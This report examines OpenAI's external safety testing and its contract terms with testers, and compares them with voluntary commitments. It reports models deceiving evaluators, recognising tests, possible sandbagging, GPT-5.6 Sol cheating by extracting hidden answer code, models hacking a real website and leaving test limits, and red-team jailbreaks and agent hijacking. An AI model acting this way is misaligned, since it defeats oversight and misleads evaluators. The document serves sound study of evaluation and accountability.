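# OpenAI's November 2025 post on external safety testing of its models

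## What the post describes and who tests the models

OpenAI lets outside organisations and experts test its most capable AI models, usually before release. Its blog post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, published on 19 November 2025, describes how this works and includes excerpts from the contracts that testers sign. OpenAI calls the practice third-party assessment, which covers any test or review of a model, or of the developer's safety claims about it, by people outside the company.

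A company that tests its own models can repeat its mistakes without noticing, and it has a commercial interest in good results. OpenAI says outside testers guard against "self-confirmation", add evidence for release decisions and give the public more reason to trust the results. A developer may also lack the data or knowledge to test in highly specialised or classified fields, according to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum stresses that outside assessment complements a company's internal safety work and cannot replace it.

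Four organisations come up repeatedly. METR is a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, especially by acting autonomously. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, measures how well models can hack. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of hazardous biology. OpenAI says it began using outside testers with GPT-4, and the list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also starts with that model, in March 2023.

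OpenAI publishes most of the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The card also includes the company's own tests under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure severe risks and decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Its key threshold is "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

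### Independent evaluation: GPT-5

In an independent evaluation, an outside group tests the model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about what the model can do. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5, released in August 2025, for which it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, subverting oversight, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking.

The testers worked on early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI also gave them selected results from its own tests and, where needed, a guarantee that it would not retain their data. Groups working on biology and hacking tested the model both with and without its safety mitigations, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it can do. For this purpose OpenAI trains "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, including harmful ones. Several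 groups could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This reasoning may show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarizes each group's findings. METR had three weeks to test the model. It mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length counted as the time a skilled human would need. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5's reasoning version, with an uncertainty range of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead its developers strategically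 about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate outside human control.

METR based those conclusions partly on things it could not measure. It asked OpenAI whether training had given the model any incentive to hide its reasoning, and whether the company knew of evidence that contradicted METR's results. OpenAI answered no to both. METR found this background very useful and was much more confident in its conclusions than in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also ran an automated monitor over the reasoning from 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, staff who read transcripts by hand found the model reasoning about being tested and, in one case, correctly naming METR's test. METR cautioned that the risks it studied can arise while a company uses a model internally, or if someone steals it, so the best moment for safeguards had already passed by the time METR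 received access.

Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations, with more than 4,600 samples, designed to elicit covert or deceptive behaviour. GPT-5's reasoning version deceived in about 4% of samples, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only GPT-5. The improvement is hard to interpret because the model often reasoned about the purpose of an evaluation and what the grader was looking for, so Apollo could not easily tell whether it was generally honest or was behaving well for the test.

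Pattern Labs, as it was then called, tested GPT-5 on hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs judged that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. SecureBio found GPT-5 roughly level with o3 in biology. On its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, GPT-5 scored 41.4%, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their fields. With its mitigations on, GPT-5 refused all of SecureBio's harder tasks, so the testers needed the unrestricted "helpful-only" version to get answers they could score.

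OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High capability in biology but not in hacking. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the biology threshold, and said it applied the label mainly to prepare for later, stronger versions. The outside testers' results are consistent with that decision but do not appear to have been the reason for it.

This kind of testing continued in 2026. In April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for one week, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, and published its own report. The newer checkpoint scored 52.0% on the virology test, beating every human expert who had taken it. SecureBio also reported that the model sometimes declined a task and then gave part of the answer anyway. In June, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers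 to a questionnaire about risk. In November, OpenAI began embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the developer's offices and systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants.

### Methodology review: gpt-oss

Sometimes outsiders check the developer's methods and evidence without repeating the tests, which OpenAI calls methodology review. Its example is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. Anyone can download open weights and train them further, including for harmful purposes, and OpenAI cannot recall them or add safeguards later. So before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, making it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and checked whether the result reached High capability.

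Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and skills needed to rerun that work. OpenAI argued that independent evaluations were therefore unlikely to reveal the worst case, and that outsiders would help more by examining its methods. It recruited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang.

The reviewers received an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the equivalent of a system card. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss itself after receiving the reviewers' comments, so the comments could still change those experiments.

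The review's scope was narrow, as METR says in its own account. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, deal with drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, which is arguably the question the public would most want an outsider to answer.

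Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the errors in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could decide whether it counted as High. In response, OpenAI added training data containing biology protocols with deliberate errors and reran the models on a corrected version of the test. It also specified the resources it assumed an attacker would have and published data on refusals, so that readers could tell whether a model had refused to answer or lacked the ability.

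Counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted differ by source. METR says OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's own table add up to 8. METR classes five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partially addressed. In the model card, OpenAI combines all three reviewers' recommendations and says it acted on 11 of 22, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. The two tallies are consistent only if the reviewers' lists overlapped. Otherwise, the other two reviewers would have made only five recommendations but labelled six urgent.

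OpenAI also published its reasons for turning down the other three urgent items. One reviewer wanted every test run with a method that takes the best of several attempts, but OpenAI expected little gain from a full rerun. Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also declined to compare refusals between open and closed models because it expected to learn little.

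METR's sixth urgent item, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and the reasons for them, remained unresolved. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model fell short of High. METR could examine how OpenAI had measured the model but could not see the threshold for High, which is a serious gap in a methodology review.

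Even a well-scoped review has limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this kind of review misses implementation errors and other problems that appear only when somebody runs the tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also had SecureBio test the fine-tuned model directly. SecureBio found that the model generally outperformed DeepSeek's R1-0528, the open-weight baseline, but was less reliable than OpenAI's o3.

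### Expert probing: the biology panels

OpenAI's third form of assessment, expert probing, relies more on personal judgement than on benchmarks. Specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and score its usefulness in a survey. In the post's example, a panel of biologists devised their own end-to-end scenarios and tried them on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They then rated how much the guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

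OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the details for ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours on the exercise. Some tasks required knowledge, such as finding and troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, while others required the model to act, for instance by downloading genomes or operating biological design software. The experts rated the model's success at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They placed it near a specialist's level on knowledge tasks. It did worse when it had to act, partly because of technical glitches and incomplete answers.

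The experts had mixed views on how much the model would help novices. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring disciplines, who already have laboratory experience, would benefit most. An inexperienced user would still need practical skill and critical judgement, because the model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried more about a resourceful novice who kept trying. No novices took part, so the scores are the experts' informed guesses about other people. OpenAI used the scores as one input among several when it decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology.

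Less public information is available about the panel's work on GPT-5. OpenAI says in the post that it shared the panel's work in the system cards for both launches, but the GPT-5 card's overview of biological tests lists no expert panel. The card does describe biologists working on the model in a different role.

OpenAI separates expert probing from red teaming, in which testers attack specific safeguards to see whether they hold. For GPT-5, it hired 19 red teamers with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for bioweapons, and that its monitoring system would have blocked all three. The expert panel for ChatGPT Agent had far less protection to defeat because it used a helpful-only model, which does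 not refuse requests. The panel's task was to assess what a person could do with the answers.

### The government institutes

Two government bodies also test OpenAI's models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI names them once in the November post, near its end, in a list of work that runs alongside the three forms of assessment, but doesn't explain what they do. It had described their work two months earlier in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

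CAISI had evaluated OpenAI's models for more than a year in hacking, chemistry, biology and other fields that bear on national security. In July 2025 it tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team understand how the system was built, and the team attacked the product after release. It found two new vulnerabilities. At first the team thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

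UK AISI's work was longer and more closely tied to the company's engineers. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. The institute tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse with universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy documents on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also selectively turned off protections, including the system that bans offending accounts. Real attackers would not have this help, which was meant to let the institute find weaknesses faster than they could. The list of what OpenAI provided is longer than any the November post gives for its private assessors.

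UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. The fixes included correcting configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering any moderation. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end, and that developing a universal attack took sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings. But when GPT-5 came out, OpenAI was still patching one UK AISI jailbreak that had evaded every layer of protection.

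The GPT-5 card also mentions a "newly signed, updated agreement" with CAISI, which covers scientific collaboration and evaluations before and after release. In June, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that the company would comply with President Trump's voluntary executive order on AI. Three weeks later, Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that it had agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

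CAISI has a new name that includes the term "Super Intelligence", and is now abbreviated CAISSI. When OpenAI announced a research agreement with Poland's NASK institute in October 2026, it said that security flaws in AI agents had been found and fixed through its work with CAISSI and UK AISI. In early November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

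## What testers may see, what they may publish and how they are paid

### Access to models

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models and information that it plans to make public or considers ready for production. It provides more, such as a helpful-only model or internal information, only when an evaluation requires it, and it then demands stricter security. The post doesn't list which evaluations qualify, so OpenAI decides case by case.

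In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI reported that the deepest access it gave testers before releasing o3 was to a helpful-only or base model. It did not select the survey's two deeper options, which were an interface for fine-tuning the model without safety checks and direct access to its weights or internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works). The longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap.

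The form of access determines what a tester can find out. With a public model, a tester sees what users will get, safeguards included. If OpenAI switches off the filters around the model, a tester can tell what the model itself refuses from what the filters catch. A helpful-only version doesn't have the model's own refusals either.

Testers who receive early checkpoints can report before release, but the version they test may not be the one released. METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on the same day as OpenAI's post. It received one checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

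Access to the chain of thought can change how a tester interprets a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think high scores might block its release or lead to "unlearning". The model answered correctly anyway, which suggested it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. Reading the reasoning also exposes cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases.

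OpenAI wrote in the playbook that METR and Apollo had used this access since GPT-5, but they did not get it for every model. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, but Apollo could not, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. It had to use the older GPT-5.5 as its baseline for how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time.

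Zero data retention protects a tester's methods by keeping their private questions out of the company's logs. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers could have zero data retention on request, but that it was not always technically possible before release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the version that let METR see the model's reasoning came without zero data retention. METR examined the reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging, but the sample was too small for it to draw a confident conclusion.

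OpenAI answered METR's questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as it had for GPT-5. It said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

By June 2026, METR relied on OpenAI's information for a central part of its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust, and it based its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

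OpenAI has also begun to advise testers on method. In the playbook, it asks groups that measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because a model's score depends on the tools and memory around it. This is a reasonable minimum, but Codex does not always bring out a model's best performance. In METR's preliminary comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of under one hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own setup, though the two sets of tasks differed somewhat.

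Testing with weaker safeguards can also put outsiders at risk. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had reached the public internet and acted outside the intended limits during hacking tests by UK AISI and Irregular. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers that block hacking. Irregular had meant to isolate its test but misconfigured it, and a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests to GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

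OpenAI promised to review its rules for testers, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards and what isolation and monitoring it expects. Three days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also promised to give testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. Neither announcement contains the revised rules. UK AISI was more specific about changes to its own rules. Its staff must now justify internet access for a test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions in real time.

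### The contract clauses

Third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements so that OpenAI can share confidential information with them. An appendix to the November post contains three passages from OpenAI's contracts, which the company calls "illustrative excerpts". They seem to come from more than one agreement. Two use the term "Supplier" for the tester, while the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" and has different exceptions. OpenAI does not say which testers signed which version, so this section treats them separately, as supplier terms and researcher terms.

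Under the supplier terms, the tester must hold all "Confidential Information" in strict confidence, use it only to perform services for OpenAI and take all reasonably necessary steps to protect it. METR (2026) says that it has six levels of confidentiality and that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

Under the agreement, Confidential Information covers anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns through the work. It also covers the "Supplier Work Product", which the excerpts do not define but which presumably means whatever the tester produces under the contract. The terms of the agreement are confidential too. A tester's own findings are therefore secret from the start, and the tester cannot freely tell anyone what restrictions apply.

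The restrictions do not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show it already had, or that it rightfully receives from someone else. They would probably not cover test questions that a group wrote before signing the contract.

A clause on research publications lets the tester use its work for research, publication or education on three conditions: the use is not commercial, it discloses no Confidential Information without advance written permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. Under this clause, a company that sells security services probably could not use its findings in its advertising, even if OpenAI had approved them for a research paper.

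The publication clause also makes "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with their outputs and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A Non-Public Model is any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date, regardless of when the test took place. If a group tests a version in July and OpenAI releases it in August, that version is non-public for a paper in July but public for one in September.

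The researcher terms are looser. The duty of confidentiality ends two years after information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. This exception could be broad, since a company may well regard its unreleased models and training methods as trade secrets, and the excerpt has no procedure for resolving disagreements. The terms also exempt material in a noncommercial research publication if OpenAI approved it in writing or if it results from a publicly available version.

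The researcher terms contain two further exceptions that do not appear in the supplier excerpts, though they may be elsewhere in the supplier agreement. A tester may disclose information it developed independently, if the people who did the work had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. A tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

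### A worked example

A tester may find that a model can complete a hacking challenge that every earlier model failed, and want to describe the result in a noncommercial research report. Whether the tester needs OpenAI's approval depends on the version of the model it tested and the contract it signed.

| Version tested | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Written approval needed | No approval needed |
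| Checkpoint that never ships | Written approval needed, with no time limit in the excerpts | Written approval needed for two years, or longer for a trade secret |
| Helpful-only version | Same as for the checkpoint | Same as for the checkpoint |

The two sets of terms differ most clearly on the released model. The researcher can publish because anyone can use the version that produced the result. The supplier's finding is still work product, which is itself confidential even though the model is public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who independently test the deployed model may publish without approval, but that results from before the release require it. This is closer to the researcher terms. METR also says that it can freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that is now public. A supplier might gain the same freedom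 by repeating the test after release, outside the contract, since the new result would arguably not be work product.

A checkpoint that is never released remains a Non-Public Model indefinitely. Under the researcher terms, the tester could publish without approval after two years, but it is unclear when that period begins for something the tester discovered rather than something OpenAI disclosed. Two years is also a long wait in this field, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. Testers do rely on such checkpoints. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning in 31 attempts at AI research tasks, 11 of which came from an early checkpoint, and published its findings after OpenAI had approved the report.

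A helpful-only version stays non-public even after the ordinary version of the same model is released. In practice, this matters more than it does for a checkpoint. Once a model is out, a tester can repeat most checkpoint tests on the public version and may get similar results, but often cannot repeat helpful-only tests because the public model may refuse the task. The tests that reveal most about dangerous abilities are therefore among the hardest to publish without OpenAI's consent. There are good reasons to withhold some results, such as instructions that would help an attacker, but the clauses do not distinguish hazardous details from the fact that a model passed a test.

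### What OpenAI's review has changed

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts give it wider power. They require written approval without stating grounds for refusal, a deadline for a decision or a right of appeal. The full agreements may contain such limits, but OpenAI had good reason to include them in the excerpts, which it published to explain publication rights and expectations for review.

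The stated purpose of OpenAI's review leaves room for disagreement, because a check for factual accuracy could easily extend to a disputed conclusion. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety or risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over the content of its own system cards, although it shows testers any summaries of their work before release.

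METR has disclosed only small changes to its model assessments. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions to its GPT-5 report in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI, and details and specific wording from its checklist of questions for OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The missing checklist wording arguably matters most to readers because METR's conclusions depended partly on OpenAI's answers.

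METR made one material edit to its post about the gpt-oss review. Its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High capability had referred to differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR's conclusions did not change, but the edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partially addressed. Readers cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two versions.

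Public reports leave out the details of some information that testers receive. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that let it judge more confidently. The published table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions, so readers have to trust METR that its upper limit, a time horizon of 20 hours, was justified.

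OpenAI's feedback had a broader effect on an August 2026 report about an incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, says the authors also corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR had reported no changes of tone in its model evaluations. The authors may have agreed with the suggestions, and an incident investigation may have had different terms from a model evaluation, but edits to emphasis and tone go beyond protecting confidential information and correcting facts.

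### Payment

OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. The compensation may be direct payment, subsidised use of its models (through credits, for example), or both. OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on the results of an assessment. It gave the Future of Life Institute a similar assurance about o3, for which it had sometimes paid private consultants. The contract excerpts do not cover payment and the post gives no amounts, so the only public evidence for the rule is OpenAI's own statements. The rule forbids a bonus for a favourable report, but a tester may still hope that OpenAI will hire it again.

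METR says it does not accept compensation for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. It describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals. UK AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

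OpenAI and METR define compensation differently. OpenAI counts subsidised model use as compensation, so by its definition METR does receive some. METR's policy means it does not need OpenAI's money to pay its staff. But it still benefits from free tokens that it would otherwise have to buy, and it cannot test unreleased models without OpenAI's permission.

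## How the arrangements compare with OpenAI's White House and Seoul commitments

The November post cites neither the White House commitments OpenAI made to the Biden administration in July 2023 nor the commitments it made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets are voluntary and cover outside testing. OpenAI signed the 2026 White House Accord ten months after the post.

### The wording

OpenAI published the eight 2023 commitments in the post *Moving AI governance forward*. The first commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. Companies promised a detailed testing regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" of models in scope. The White House said in its summary that independent experts would do part of the testing, which would take place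 before release.

The companies also promised to publish reports on major new models, covering safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. They could leave out dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They also committed to rewarding outsiders for finding and reporting flaws, for example through bug bounties.

The Seoul commitments, which the UK government published, focus more on how a company manages risk. A company's risk assessments should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by "independent third-party evaluators" and its home government. The company should set thresholds for intolerable risk with input from trusted actors. It must also explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking that it follows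 the framework.

Because of the words "if at all", a company could honour that last promise by explaining that outsiders play no part. The 2023 wording is firmer, since a company that used no independent experts on a major release would break it.

### Item by item

| Promise | What the November post shows | What the post leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: independent experts help test major new models | Outside tests before release, with GPT-5 as the main example | Whether every major release gets them |
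| 2023: tests cover weapons, hacking, tool use, self-copying and bias | Outside tests in biology, hacking, autonomy and scheming | Who outside the company tests for radiological risks or bias |
| 2023: the company publishes its test results | Summaries in system cards and some reports by testers | What OpenAI leaves out |
| 2023: rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Nothing | How this work relates to contracted testing |
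| Seoul: risk assessments consider outside results | Outside input informs release decisions and changed the gpt-oss experiments | Whether an outside result has ever delayed or stopped a release |
| Seoul: trusted actors help set risk thresholds | Nothing | Who outside OpenAI, if anyone, helped define "High" capability |
| Seoul: the company explains outsiders' part in assessing risks | Three forms of assessment, contract excerpts and a rule on payment | Which testers work under which terms |
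| Seoul: the company explains outsiders' part in judging its framework and its compliance | Methodology review of some tests under the framework | Whether anyone outside checks that OpenAI follows it |

The post is strongest on the seventh row. OpenAI promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders help it assess the risks of its models, and the post does this well, though it doesn't mention the promise. OpenAI describes the outsiders' role in some detail and prints contract terms it could have kept private.

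The arrangements are much weaker on thresholds and compliance. OpenAI did not share its thresholds for High capability even with METR, and outsiders can hardly judge whether a company follows its framework without knowing its thresholds. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm from publishing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. But they are still supposed to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, so OpenAI may have given CAISI information that METR did not get.

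The 2023 promise in the first row is about red teaming, which OpenAI's post mentions only briefly and separates from its three forms of assessment. OpenAI is probably not in breach, because the 2023 text treats red teaming as one kind of safety and capability evaluation, so the independent evaluations of GPT-5 plausibly count. The gpt-oss methodology review fits the promise less well, though SecureBio's separate test of the fine-tuned model is closer to it.

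It is also unclear which models the 2023 promise covers. It applies only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", of which GPT-4 is one example. If this means the frontier of July 2023, the promise covers most of OpenAI's major models since then. If the frontier moves forward with each release, it may not cover a weaker model like gpt-oss, although OpenAI brought in outsiders for that model anyway.

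### OpenAI's own account to the OECD

Seven months before the post, OpenAI described its outside testing in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire response published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The report fills some of the gaps in the table, particularly on red teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They had several months with versions of the model whose training and safeguards were at different stages of completion.

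That is a broader group than the specialist organisations in the November post, and probably a better fit for the societal risks in the 2023 text. But it is a single example from 2024, and the report gives no figures on whether later models got the same treatment.

OpenAI describes METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". It says it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", citing Apollo's tests of scheming and METR's tests of autonomy for o1. That qualification lets OpenAI decide what is relevant and makes the statement weaker than the 2023 promise to publish test results, although that promise also has an exception for dangerous material.

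The questionnaire also covers flaws that outsiders report without being hired as assessors. OpenAI runs a bug bounty through the company Bugcrowd and has a separate form for reporting unexpected behaviour by its models. It does not say in that answer whether the bounty pays for unsafe model behaviour, which the 2023 commitment explicitly mentions, or only for ordinary security flaws. These channels are useful alongside the contracted work because they are open to people who have no agreement with OpenAI.

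A later question is whether and how the company uses independent outside expertise to identify and assess risks. OpenAI answers yes and refers the reader back to its description of red teaming. It does not explain what makes an assessor independent.

### Independence, publication and access

The 2023 White House text calls for "independent domain experts" and the Seoul text mentions independent evaluators, but neither defines independence. Neither limits how much the developer can pay a tester, requires disclosure of other business between them, or sets rules for who chooses the tester. A consultant whom OpenAI selects and pays could probably count as independent under both. OpenAI's promise never to make payment depend on results goes further than either text.

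Publication is also largely up to the developer. OpenAI promised in the White House commitments to publish its own reports, and in Seoul to explain publicly how it manages risk. Neither promise gives testers a right to publish their findings, so OpenAI's requirement for written approval of some publications is compatible with both. OpenAI could refuse to approve an outside group's excellent report and still comply, as long as it published an adequate account of its own.

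Neither set of commitments specifies a minimum level of access, so the developer does not have to provide a helpful-only model, the chain of thought or any particular amount of testing time. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would count as much as METR's three weeks with GPT-5. This is arguably the biggest weakness in the commitments, since a company can meet them with a test that the tester considers inadequate.

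Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments require the tester to state publicly whether its time and access were sufficient. Such a requirement could still leave these details open, and there are reasons to do so. Methods were immature in 2023, and a fixed rule might have required tests that soon became useless. A review of methods also needs different access from a hacking test.

### How researchers have scored OpenAI

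In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani used a detailed rubric based on the eight 2023 commitments to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

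OpenAI's lead is evidence that it tells the public more than its competitors do, but weaker evidence about the quality of its outside testing. The overall score also covers areas such as watermarking and research on societal risks. Because the method rewards disclosure, a company that tests thoroughly in private could score lower than one that clearly describes a superficial test. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

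The study came out three months before the November post, so the score does not reflect the contract excerpts, which would probably have helped OpenAI on transparency. The post would also have been an obvious place to follow the recommendation and set out the company's testing against each promise.

### The 2026 White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, alongside leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

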